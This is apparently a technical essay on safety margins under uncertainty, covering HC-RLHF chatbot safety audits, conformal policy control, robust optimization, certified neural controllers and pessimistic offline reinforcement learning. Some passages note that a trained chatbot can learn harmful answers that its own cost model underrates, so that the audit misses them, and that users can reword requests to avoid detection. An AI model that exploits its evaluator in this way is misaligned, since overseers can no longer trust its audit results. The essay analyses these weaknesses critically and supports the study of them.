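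| B | Batch term | Test term | K | K as a multiple of the test's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 48 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 24 |
| 1,024 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 10 |

The batch term is the largest under every interpretation, by a factor of 4 to 23. In the terms used for earlier Seldonian algorithms, the inflation factor k is between 10 and 48.

Sampling noise alone would justify a much smaller margin. If training estimates the cost from 1,024 answers and the audit uses 4,000, the pass-rate formula for Seldonian algorithms gives a 95% pass rate at a k of about 3.8, assuming no selection bias. Some extra margin is sensible to cover that bias, and because training only steers the average cost toward its limit rather than holding it there. But neither reason leads to the particular values of 4 and 2.

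Unlike a doubled error bar, the batch term does not shrink as the company collects more data, unless the company also enlarges the batches.

Because the margin K multiplies the standard deviation of the costs, a model can partly meet the requirement by making its costs more uniform. This is useful when it removes the most harmful answers. But differentiation shows that the average cost plus K standard deviations also falls when the cost rises for an answer more than 1/K standard deviations below the average. At K = 0.97, this applies to answers only slightly more than one standard deviation safer than average, so training would somewhat favor making the safest answers less safe. At K = 0.20, the cutoff is five standard deviations and the effect is negligible.

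### What the experiments measured

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. To check the guarantee, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset.

An algorithm that returned unsafe models 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 independent trials without a failure, so the result narrowly supports the promised 10% limit. It provides no evidence about how well the audit catches unsafe models, because the audit was never given one.

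A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2-3B at five limits, using 72,000 training examples and one run per method at each limit.

| Limit on average cost (τ) | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

One would expect this if the margin matters most when the limit is hard to meet. But if the two unsafe results were distributed at random among the ten runs, there would be a 22% chance that both came from Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial per limit is not enough to establish a failure rate.

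A version of GPT-4 (gpt-4o-mini) also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. For Llama 3.2-3B, HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. For Qwen2.5-3B, it won 57 and lost 29 on helpfulness, and won 49 and lost 33 on harmlessness. If the methods were equally good, leads as large as those on helpfulness would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and leads as large as those on harmlessness would occur roughly 6% to 10% of the time.

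HC-RLHF improved helpfulness more clearly than harmlessness, which is odd for a method with a stricter limit on harm. This may be because the methods also use different optimizers. Safe RLHF uses PPO, a common algorithm, while HC-RLHF uses a simpler one that generates two answers to each prompt and compares them. A better optimizer could have raised helpfulness by more than the margin lowered it.

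Measuring how the margin affects helpfulness would require training the same model several times with the same optimizer, changing only ρ₁ or ρ₂. The HC-RLHF paper includes no such test in its main results or appendix. Its experiments show that HC-RLHF as a whole did not lose helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF, but they do not isolate the effect of the margin.

The margin seems to have been larger than necessary. The pass rate was 100%, so a smaller margin might have been enough. The cost model also rated 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe, which suggests that their average cost was well below zero. A company might want that extra safety, but it could get it openly by lowering τ rather than through a correction for noise.

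### The audit uses the same cost model as training

The safety test uses fresh prompts, but it scores the answers with the same cost model used to train the chatbot. If the chatbot has learned a style of harmful answer that the cost model scores as less harmful than it is, the test will make the same error. As with the spam filter and the archive header, neither more test data nor a larger K would help.

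Cost models make mistakes. Dai and colleagues' cost models matched 85% to 96% of crowdworkers' safety labels on test answers, and about 75% of their harm rankings. Earlier models had produced those answers, and the cost models could be less accurate on answers optimized to get low scores from them.

Another difficulty is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels. This training doesn't tie a cost of zero to what people consider safe, so passing at τ = 0 doesn't clearly show how many of a model's answers people would call harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that rankings also require one of two harmless answers to receive the higher cost. It gives an example of a safe answer that Safe RLHF's cost model scored at 0.80, on the unsafe side of zero.

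Human labels would make the audit more independent. Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers and people label 4,000 held-out answers. If the test has a 10% error rate, its allowance would be only about 0.4 percentage points, so a model with 4.5% harmful answers would pass. The company would need to pay for this labelling only once per audit.

Even if every cost is accurate, a model can meet a limit on the average cost while giving some unsafe answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the pair meets a limit of zero although one answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". When they trained Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, the average cost was −6.92, well below a limit of zero, yet the same cost model rated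 23% of the answers as unsafe. GPT-4o rated 54% as unsafe, but mostly on different and deliberately difficult prompts, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

To fix this, they penalize only positive costs, so that a very safe answer cannot offset a harmful one. This cut the share of unsafe answers from 23% to 9% according to the cost model, and from 54% to 31% according to GPT-4o. The average reward was also slightly higher than before safety training, whereas Safe RLHF had lowered it. An audit could likewise test the share of answers with positive costs.

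The guarantee also depends on the mix of prompts staying the same. Suppose 10% of prompts invite harmful answers, and the model's answers to them have an average harm score of 4, while its answers to the rest average −5. The overall average is −4.1. If the share of risky prompts rises to 60%, the average rises to 0.4 and the model is over the limit, although its answer to any given prompt has not changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that users may also reword their requests to avoid detection.

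### Setting the margin after training

HC-RLHF requires choosing how cautious to be before training begins. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) places no restriction on training and adds the caution afterwards. The method starts with a safe policy, whose rate of violations the user already accepts, and an optimized policy that may be unsafe, and uses data to decide how far the deployed policy may move from the first toward the second.

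The deployed policy takes each answer's probability under the optimized policy, caps it at β times the answer's probability under the safe policy, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the safe policy gives three possible answers probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the optimized policy gives them 30%, 20% and 50%. With β = 2, only the third answer exceeds its cap, which is 10%, and rescaling gives probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. The deployed policy matches the safe policy when β is very small and the optimized policy when β is very large.

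The user chooses only the acceptable rate of violations, α. To find β, the algorithm reweights records from earlier policies, beginning with the safe one, by importance sampling, as in the insulin experiment. It raises β in small steps and stops before the estimated violation rate exceeds α. Choosing the largest β that appeared safe anywhere in the range would favour values whose violation rates were underestimated by chance, which is the optimizer's curse again.

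The margin comes from adding one imaginary record that has the worst possible outcome and the largest weight any new record could have. If all the weights are equal and α is 20%, 100 real records may contain 19 violations, because the imaginary record makes it 20 out of 101, just under 20%, while ten real records may contain only one violation. As β rises, the imaginary record's weight tends to rise, so the margin grows as the policy moves away from behaviour that the data cover well.

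When violations either happen or don't, Prinster and colleagues prove that the average violation rate is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε

where ε measures how much β would change, relative to its size, if one record were different. With α = 20% and ε = 0.02, the limit is 21.6%. The proof assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations. The guarantee also differs in kind from a Seldonian one. It limits the violation rate averaged over many calibrations, so an individual calibration can produce a policy that exceeds α, whereas HC-RLHF limits how often it returns a model that breaks its limit.

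The largest effect came from a small language model proposing sequences in an artificial version of biological molecule design. The share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80% without control, but followed the chosen limit with it. Fairly loose limits, with α above 60%, even led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the optimizer wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences. In a separate optimization problem with α = 40%, a standard method exceeded the limit, while the controlled version stayed well below it and found comparable or better solutions. The method also kept violations to its 20% target when choosing training data for three prediction tasks, and sometimes led to more accurate predictions than uncontrolled selection.

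These results show that a margin can sometimes improve performance, at least where violations waste effort, but not that it can do so for chatbots, since a harmful answer may be exactly what a user wanted. Prinster and colleagues' one experiment on answers to medical questions used a related method that removes doubtful claims from finished answers and does not control the policy.

Conformal policy control has some practical advantages over HC-RLHF. A company can change α without retraining, so it is fairly easy to measure how much performance is lost at each level of caution. The company can also deploy a restrained version of a model that a Seldonian audit would reject. Calibration can use human labels on the safe model's answers, so it does not need the cost model that the chatbot was trained against. Both methods, however, assume that the mix of prompts stays the same.

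Long answers may be a serious obstacle. The molecule experiment used sequences of 32 symbols, while a chatbot's answer can be hundreds of words long. If the optimized model makes each of 300 words 5% more likely than the safe model does, the whole answer becomes about 2 million times more likely. Any modest β would rule out nearly everything the chatbot had learned, and a β large enough to allow it would put so much weight on the imaginary record that the calibration would probably fail.

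## Robust optimization and the price of a larger uncertainty set

In robust optimization, a branch of operations research, the margin is the size of the *uncertainty set*, the set of values the planner specifies that the uncertain quantities might take. The planner looks for the plan that does best when those quantities take their worst values in the set. A larger set protects against more possibilities, but usually leads to a plan that does less well on the planner's objective.

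*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) sets out the basic assumptions. The user has to supply the uncertainty set but doesn't need to know how likely each value in it is. The plan must satisfy every constraint for every value in the set. If the real values fall outside the set, the plan is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraints.

Suppose a truck can carry 4,000 kg. Its crates are labelled 40 kg, but each label may be wrong by up to 4 kg in either direction. A planner who trusts the labels loads 100 crates. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, the truck is overloaded about half the time. A planner who allows for every crate weighing 44 kg loads only 90, even though the crates will almost certainly never all be that heavy at once.

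The shape of the set matters as well as its size. If each weight can vary freely within its own range, the planner has to add up the largest possible errors, so four crates with errors of up to 4 kg each need an allowance of 16 kg. An ellipsoidal set leaves out the cases where every error is at its largest at once. In the simplest version, the allowance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, or 8 kg for the same crates. Either allowance depends on the plan, so the optimizer can reduce it by choosing items with smaller errors.

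Planning for the worst case can also waste performance in ordinary conditions, because two plans that are equally good in the worst case may perform differently the rest of the time. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy by Iancu and Trichakis, who run a second optimization that improves the result for the expected values without making the worst case any worse. This reduces the performance lost to the margin.

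### A budget for how much can go wrong

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, gave planners a way to choose a level of protection between 90 crates and 100. For each constraint, the planner allows any Γ of the n uncertain quantities to take their worst values while the others stay at their expected values. Setting Γ = 0 means trusting the labels, and Γ = n is full protection. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance that the plan breaks the constraint is at most

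exp(−Γ²/2n)

For a limit of 5%, Γ has to be about 2.45√n. With 100 crates this is 24.5, so the planner allows for an extra 98 kg and loads 97 crates. Because independent errors tend to cancel, the share of quantities that need protection falls as n grows, from 77% for ten quantities to 24% for 100 and 2.4% for 10,000.

Bertsimas and Sim illustrated the loss with a knapsack problem, in which the planner picks the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. There were 200 items, and each weight could be wrong by 10%. The best selection was worth 5,592 with no protection and 5,283 with full protection, a loss of 5.5%. With Γ at about 37, the loss was only 1.5%. By the formula above, the chance of exceeding the weight limit is then at most 3.4%, and a sharper bound in the same paper lowers that maximum to 0.6%.

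The formula has to hold for every symmetric distribution, so it is usually too cautious. In the worst case, every error is as large as possible in one direction or the other. The allowance is then 2.45 standard deviations of the total error, compared with 1.645 for an ordinary test at the 5% level, so the inflation factor k is about 1.5. If the errors are spread evenly over their ranges, the same allowance is 4.2 standard deviations, and the chance of overloading the truck is about 0.001%.

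But the formula can also be far too optimistic if the errors have a common cause. If the scale that weighed the crates reads low, all 97 crates may weigh 44 kg each, which would put the truck 268 kg over its limit. Only an uncertainty set that includes this case would prevent the overload.

### What protection costs in a heat and power network

Jiang, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Dispatch of Combined Heat and Power Systems*, measured the cost of different budgets. They planned one winter day, in five-minute steps, for a simulated network that supplies electricity and heat. Solar output and demand were uncertain, and forecasts gave a range for each. The method plans for the forecast values but tightens the system's limits, so that forecast errors within the uncertainty set cannot push the system over a real limit. At one step, for example, a generator's permitted output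 narrows from 0.8–2.0 to 0.93–1.87, which removes about a fifth of its range.

Here Γ limits the total error in each forecast over the day's 288 steps. Γ = 10 allows as much total error as ten steps at the worst value. The researchers tested the plans on 1,000,000 random samples.

| Protection | Expected cost | Saving compared with full protection | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $65,265 | – | none, by design |
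| Γ = 10 | $64,362 | $903 (1.4%) | 3.5% |
| Γ = 2 | $63,322 | $1,943 (3.0%) | 16.5% |

The first reduction in protection saves $258 for each percentage point it adds to the violation rate, and the next saves only $80. Whether either is worthwhile depends on the cost of a violation, such as an overloaded generator, and the plan's objective leaves that cost out. Suppose the violation rate is the share of days on which the system breaks a limit. Full protection is then cheapest if such a day costs more than about $25,800, Γ = 10 if it costs between $8,000 and $25,800, and Γ = 2 if it costs less than $8,000.

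Robust planning can also take a lot of computing time because standard methods add many variables to the problem. One such method took 779 seconds to plan the day, while tightening the limits in advance cut this to about 8 seconds.

The million test samples came from the same forecast ranges that Jiang and colleagues used to tighten the limits, so the violation rates are reliable only if those ranges are accurate. If the ranges are too narrow, even the plan with full protection could break its limits on a real day, and this test would not reveal it.

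### Building the set from past data

Planners have used budgeted sets for more than 20 years, usually treating the ranges and Γ as given. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, knew of no earlier method that builds these sets from recorded scenarios and guarantees how well the resulting plan performs. Their method compares a proposed set with the records using two numbers:

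- β is the factor by which costs in the set would have to rise to cover every recorded scenario. It is high when the set is too small.
- α is the factor by which recorded costs, or averages of them, would have to rise to cover everything in the set. It is high when the set is too large.

If a planner optimizes for the set, the resulting plan's worst cost in the records is at most αβ times the lowest that any plan could achieve. This is because the plan's worst recorded cost is at most β times its worst cost in the set. Its worst cost in the set is no higher than that of the plan that is best for the records, and that plan's worst cost in the set is at most α times its worst recorded cost.

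Suppose a courier can divide deliveries between two routes, and on every recorded day one route took 4 hours and the other took 2. The planner gives each route a range of 2 to 4 hours. With Γ = 1, the set matches the records and αβ is 1. With Γ = 2, both routes can take 4 hours on the same day, and αβ rises to 1.33. Every division of the deliveries then has a worst case of 4 hours, so the optimizer may send everything down one route, although an even split would have averaged 3 hours on every recorded day. Having no protection (Γ = 0) is equally harmful in this example, because every division then seems to take 2 hours and αβ is again 1.33.

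In another example from the paper, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the plan's worst cost could be up to 56% higher than necessary. Finding α exactly is computationally hard for large problems, but Fairbrother and colleagues report that approximate methods quickly produce sets with nearly the best possible guarantee. The guarantee covers only the recorded scenarios, and future costs may be worse than any of them.

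### The smallest margin for a given guarantee

In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) worked out how much margin a planner needs to limit *disappointment* when the data are only a sample. Disappointment occurs when a decision's true expected loss is higher than predicted. Their theorem assumes a finite list of d possible outcomes and T independent samples from a fixed distribution.

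If the planner predicts costs with the sample average, disappointment can occur about half the time, however large the sample is. Van Parys and colleagues therefore required its probability to fall roughly as e^(−rT) or faster as the sample grows, whatever the true distribution. The planner chooses r, and a higher r is stricter. Among all predictors that meet this requirement (and that vary continuously with the data), they proved that one always gives the lowest predicted cost. It is

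the highest expected cost under any distribution P for which I(P̂, P) ≤ r

Here P̂ is the distribution of outcomes in the sample, and I is the *relative entropy*:

I(P̂, P) = Σ P̂(i) × log(P̂(i)/P(i))

Relative entropy is zero if P matches the sample exactly and grows as P explains the sample less well. The uncertainty set is now a ball of distributions with radius r around P̂.

The proof relies on Sanov's theorem, which implies that the chance that a sample's relative entropy from the true distribution exceeds r falls roughly as e^(−rT). Otherwise, the true distribution is in the ball, so the highest expected cost in the ball is at least the true cost and there is no disappointment. If another predictor gives a lower cost for some possible sample, then some distribution in the ball has a true cost above that prediction. That distribution produces similar samples often enough that the chance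 of disappointment falls more slowly than e^(−rT).

This guarantee also covers the optimizer's curse. When the true distribution is in the ball, the prediction is high enough for every decision at once, including the one the optimizer picks. The same r therefore works for one fixed decision and for the best of thousands, at least in the limit of large samples.

When r is small, the formula is approximately

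predicted cost ≈ sample average + √(2r) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the costs in the sample. The margin grows with the square root of r, so quadrupling r only doubles the margin.

Suppose σ is 1, there are 600 samples, and the planner wants at most a 5% chance of disappointment. Setting e^(−600r) to 0.05 gives an r of about 0.005 and a margin of about 0.10. A one-sided t-test at the same level and sample size has an error allowance of 0.067, so k is again about 1.5.

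This margin is only a guide, because the theorem gives the exponential rate at which disappointment becomes rarer as data accumulate and leaves out factors that change more slowly. Under a normal approximation, the chance of disappointment is about 0.7% for a fixed decision. For the best-looking of ten equally good decisions with independent errors, it is about 7%, which is over the target. The mismatch shrinks with more data. If the planner keeps the margin at 0.10 and doubles the sample to 1,200, the target becomes 0.25% and the chance for the best-looking of the ten is 0.27%.

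Van Parys and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any sample size:

probability of disappointment ≤ (T + 1)^d × e^(−rT)

This bound is very loose. With ten possible outcomes and 600 samples, r would have to be about 0.11 to lower the bound to 5%. The approximate margin would then be 0.47, nearly five times as large.

When harm is rare, a harmful model can pass a t-test because the test data happen to contain no harm. The ball helps because it includes distributions in which harm is possible but did not occur in the sample. With r at 0.005, the worst of these has a harm rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, 600 cases have a 5% chance of containing no harm. If the limit is one harmful event in 2,000 cases, or 0.05%, a model with no harm in its test data would therefore still fail.

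The approximation based on σ loses this protection because it assumes that every outcome has occurred at least once. Many earlier papers swapped P̂ and P in the relative entropy, which also loses the protection because the ball then excludes any outcome missing from the sample. Even the correct version helps only if the planner has listed the harm as a possible outcome.

Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, found that the best approach depends on how fast disappointment must fall as data accumulates. If it must fall faster than exponentially, classical robust optimization is best. If it must fall exponentially, the relative-entropy ball is optimal. If it may fall more slowly, the best approach is to add a penalty based on the variance of the costs. A planner who keeps the target at 5% however much data arrives does not need an exponential decline, so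 a simple margin based on the standard deviation is probably the better choice.

### Neural controllers trained inside tighter limits

Tighter limits can also make it safer to replace a slow controller with a neural network. *Model predictive control* plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from the new situation. It can keep a system within limits on quantities such as temperature or speed, but solving an optimization problem at every step may take too long. A neural network that imitates the controller can run much faster, but small errors in its actions could push the system over a limit.

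Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, choose the margin before training the network:

1. They choose an error allowance, the largest error in a control action that the design will tolerate.
2. They tighten the limits so that the original controller would respect the real limits even if every action were wrong by that amount.
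3. They train the network to imitate this more cautious controller.
4. They simulate runs from random starting points and count the runs in which the network's error stays within the allowance at every step. Hoeffding's inequality turns this count into a lower bound on the true share of such runs.
5. If the bound is below the target, they add more test runs. If it is still too low at the maximum number of runs, they improve the training and try again.

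The limits must be tighter for later steps of a plan, because an early error affects everything after it. Hertneck and colleagues assume that a controller can steer the system back toward its intended path, so the tightening levels off as the plan gets longer. Some earlier methods also tolerated errors, but usually only errors smaller than a network could achieve in practice.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, applied a similar method to a standard test problem, an unstable system with two state variables and one control that can range from −2 to 2. They set the error allowance at 0.00026, small enough to meet the conditions of their stability proof. The formula for the margin assumes that every error is as large as the allowance and grows as fast as possible. Even so, the limits on the control and the state variables tighten by less than 0.02%,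 and the target region at the end of each plan shrinks by 0.3%.

Such a small margin barely restricts the controller. The researchers checked a grid of about 160,000 starting points and found only 95 from which the original controller could find a plan but the more cautious one could not. The small margin did make training harder, because the network had to be extremely accurate. It had eight hidden layers, and the researchers generated six million examples, nearly all of them for training. A larger margin would make the network easier to train but would also require tighter limits and could invalidate the stability proof.

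The target was for the error to stay within the allowance on at least 90% of runs, with only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the check would wrongly certify this. In a test on 100,000 starting points, the network succeeded on 90.95%. Yu and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that also uses the measured variance, which makes the error bar narrower when most runs have the same result.

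| Test runs | Certified share, new bound | Certified share, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| 10,000 | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 90.2% |

With 10,000 runs, the network would have failed under either bound. The pass rate therefore depends on both the margin and the size of the audit, and adding test runs took far fewer resources than training a better network.

Adding runs until the network passes has the same problem as retesting a Seldonian model. Yu and colleagues partly address this by requiring a network that passes to pass again on new starting points. Their error level is strict enough that ten attempts would raise the chance of a false pass to only about 1 in 10,000. But if the network keeps failing after retraining, their procedure ends by relaxing the target, the confidence level or the error allowance. Lowering the target makes the audit easier to pass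 without making the controller safer.

The network performs much better than its certificate suggests. It exceeded its error allowance on about 9% of runs, but in a separate test of 500,000 runs it never broke a real limit, so the violation rate is below about 0.0006% with 95% confidence. The network took 0.028 milliseconds per step, compared with 2.06 for the original controller.

### Allowing for errors in the model

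In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the original controller, the network and the test all used the same equations for the system. If those equations are wrong, the network can imitate the controller perfectly and still break a limit on the real machine.

Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control*, therefore based their margin on errors in the model. Their controller heats and cools a home, using less energy when prices are high while keeping the temperature within limits. It uses a neural network to predict how the home will respond. They compared these predictions with a detailed building simulator, used in place of a real home, and then applied *conformal prediction*, which sets a margin from a high percentile of measured errors. Each step of the plan had its own margin because errors accumulate over time.

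In a stress test, the tighter limits eliminated temperature violations for two controllers trained in advance and reduced them by 99.4% for a controller that solved an optimization problem at every step.

The researchers trained one controller together with its prediction model, and the other with a prediction model they had already trained and kept fixed. Training the two together reduced the average margin at the first step by 31% and raised the median certified share of steps within the limits from 0 to 81%. A controller with a certified share of 0 may still work well, but none of its steps are guaranteed to stay within the limits.

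During joint training, the optimizer could exploit the model by making it always predict comfortable temperatures, which would make any controller look safe. Xu and colleagues kept penalizing inaccurate predictions throughout training. They also based the certificate on the simulator's temperatures rather than the model's predictions, so a model that wrongly predicted comfortable temperatures would not help the controller pass.

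Large margins can also make planning impossible. Suppose a room has to stay between 20 and 24 degrees. If the model may be wrong by 1 degree an hour ahead, the planner can aim for anything between 21 and 23. If it may be wrong by 2.5 degrees six hours ahead, no target is safe. Xu and colleagues found that stronger certification made this problem more likely as the controller planned further ahead. Training the model to predict several steps ahead more accurately reduced the problem.

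## Pessimism in reinforcement learning from logged data

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over a series of decisions, usually by trial and error. This can do harm when the trials involve real people, and nobody can simulate a patient, a student or a customer as accurately as engineers can simulate a building to test a heating controller. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains the policy entirely on a log of past decisions and their outcomes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) presents it as an answer for settings such as clinical trials and online education, where an organization can record its normal operations without changing how it makes decisions.

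The policy gets its first real test at deployment, so deployment is the audit. This audit has no stated error allowance, so there is nothing to multiply by an inflation factor k. The margin is the penalty that training applies to actions the log covers poorly.

Held-out records are a weak substitute for deployment when a policy makes many decisions in a row. Jiang and Xie give an example with two actions, where the logging policy chose between them at random and the new policy always takes the same one. Over 20 decisions, about one record in a million matches the new policy's choices. A log of 10,000 such records has a 99% chance of containing no match, which would leave importance sampling with no usable records. Other methods estimate the value of each situation separately and need far less data, but in large problems they rely on learned estimates that may share the errors of those used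 in training.

### Why rarely tried actions look best

Suppose a log contains three actions, and the reward from each has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives one possible set of estimates.

| Action | True value | Times tried | Estimate | Penalty | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 400 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.40 | −1.30 |

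Action C is the worst, but a single lucky result puts it first. C has a 31% chance of getting the highest estimate, and when it does, that estimate averages about 1.1. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) use a similar example in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* to show that a policy can choose an action only because the log contains so little evidence about it. This is the optimizer's curse with unequal errors, which favour the noisiest option.

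The penalty in the table is 2.4 standard errors, enough to cover the errors in all three estimates at once with 95% probability. Subtracting it reduces the chance of choosing C from 31% to 0.3%.

### The pessimistic update and its guarantee

For a series of decisions, Jin and colleagues start at the last one and work backward. For each state s (the situation at the time of a decision) and action a, they compute

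pessimistic value = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

where Γ is a penalty that grows as data become scarce. The value of the next state already includes the penalties for later steps, so doubts about the future carry back to earlier decisions. The policy takes the action with the highest pessimistic value.

The guarantee requires Γ to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once, with a chosen probability. When this holds,

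loss compared with the best policy ≤ 2 × (Γ summed along the path of the best policy)

For a single decision, the proof takes one line:

value(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − Γ(chosen) ≥ estimate(best) − Γ(best) ≥ value(best) − 2Γ(best)

The outer inequalities hold because no error exceeds Γ. The middle one holds because the rule chose the action with the highest reduced estimate. The uncertainty about the chosen action drops out, so the loss depends only on how well the log covers the best action. In the example, the loss is at most 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. Adding 1,000 actions, each tried once, would raise the necessary penalty from 2.4 to about 4.1 standard errors and the bound from 0.24 to only 0.41.

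The bound is useless if the log rarely contains what the best policy would do, but no other algorithm can fully solve that problem. Jin and colleagues proved that their method is close to *minimax optimal* for a class of problems with linear structure. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that, on the hardest problems in a class, a minimax optimal algorithm needs no more data than any other algorithm.

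Penalties large enough for a proof are often too large to use. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives the formula

Γ = C × H × log(HSA/δ) / √n

for H decisions, S states and A actions, where δ is the allowed failure probability, n is the number of times the log contains the action in that state, and C is an unspecified constant. With 10 decisions, 100 states, 5 actions, δ = 5% and C = 1, the penalty is 115/√n. If each decision earns a reward of at most 1, the log needs 133 examples of an action in a given state before the penalty falls below 10, the largest total reward possible.

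### Conservative Q-learning

Counting examples doesn't work when nearly every state is new, as with camera images or a robot's joint angles. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) builds the pessimism into the training of a neural network. The network predicts Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Ordinary training moves each prediction toward a target, which is the recorded reward plus the predicted value of the policy's next action. If that action isn't in the log and the network overestimates its value, the target is too high, and the error spreads to the predictions for earlier steps.

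Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, minimizes

α × average[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)] + ½ × average[(Q(s, recorded action) − target)²]

The squared error is the ordinary training loss, and the term multiplied by α is the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the penalty is large when an unrecorded action has a much higher value than the recorded one. With two actions, values of 3 for the recorded action and 8 for the other give a penalty of about 5.0 before multiplying by α. If both values are 3, the penalty is about 0.7.

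If the network could set every value separately, the result would be

Q(s, a) = target − α × (p/q − 1)

where q is how often the log takes the action in that state and p is how often a policy that favours high Q-values would. An action that the policy takes 90% of the time and the log 1% of the time loses 89α. When p is below q, the adjustment raises the value instead, so CQL can overrate some individual actions. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the policy's average value is still an underestimate. The necessary α falls as data accumulate. But the ratio p/q does not fall if the mix of actions stays the same, so the designer has to reduce α.

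Kumar and colleagues also proved that CQL is equivalent to maximizing the reward estimated from the log, minus α times a measure of how far the policy departs from the logged behavior. Suppose a log of one repeated decision contains a common action 90% of the time and a rare one 10%, and the rare action appears 1 point better. With α = 0.05, the best policy under this formula always takes the rare action. With α = 1 it does so 14.5% of the time, and with α = 10 it does so 10.5% of the time, which is almost pure imitation. These percentages are the same whether the 1-point advantage is real or due to luck.

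CQL's results on D4RL, a set of simulated control tasks, were a large advance in 2020. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The column without a penalty shows the algorithm that CQL extends, which corresponds roughly to α = 0, while imitation corresponds to a very large α.

| Source of the data | No penalty | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, random policy | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
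| Half-cheetah, medium policy | −4.3 | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Hopper, expert policy | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, random and expert policies | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker, medium and expert policies | 1.9 | 11.3 | 98.7 |
| Robot hand with a pen, imitated data | 23.5 | 56.9 | 39.2 |

Training without a penalty failed almost everywhere except on random data, which cover many different actions. Imitation was enough when an expert had produced all the data. CQL helped most when the data mixed good and bad decisions and the policy had to copy only the good ones. CQL was not always better than imitation, as the robot hand results show.

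CQL's advantage also depended on the amount of data. With 1% of the available records from the video game Q\*bert, it scored 14,012, and the better of two rival methods scored 384. With 10% of the records, the scores were 13,856 and 8,624. In another game, Asterix, CQL was ahead with 1% of the records and slightly behind the best rival with 10%.

Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with actual ones on three hopper datasets. CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 points too low. Another pessimistic method trains several networks and uses their lowest prediction. With two networks, its predictions were too high by 3.7 million to 26 trillion points, and with 20 networks they were still too high by 2,470 to 885,000. The networks probably made similar mistakes about unfamiliar actions, and the policy learned to take those actions. When every network overestimates an action, the lowest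 prediction is also too high, so training can satisfy this kind of margin without making the policy any safer.

### Penalizing imagined rewards

MOPO, another method from 2020, learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on imagined experience. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form of its penalty. The policy receives

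predicted reward − λ × u(s, a)

where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets how much it counts. Methods of this kind often train several models and use their disagreement as u.

CQL lowers the value of actions that are rare in the log, even if their outcomes are easy to predict. A MOPO-style penalty allows the policy to depart from the logged data wherever the models' predictions agree. This allows more improvement, but the margin is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate, and models trained on the same data can share the same errors.

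### The case against pessimism

Xiao and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest version of the problem, a single choice among actions based on a fixed log. They showed that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules can all be minimax optimal. In the three-action example, an optimistic rule would add the penalty instead of subtracting it. Comparing the average loss when C is truly worth 0 with the loss when it is worth 1 helps explain why all three rules can be optimal.

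| Rule | Average loss if C is worth 0 | Average loss if C is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | under 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Neutral | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Optimistic | 0.48 | under 0.01 |

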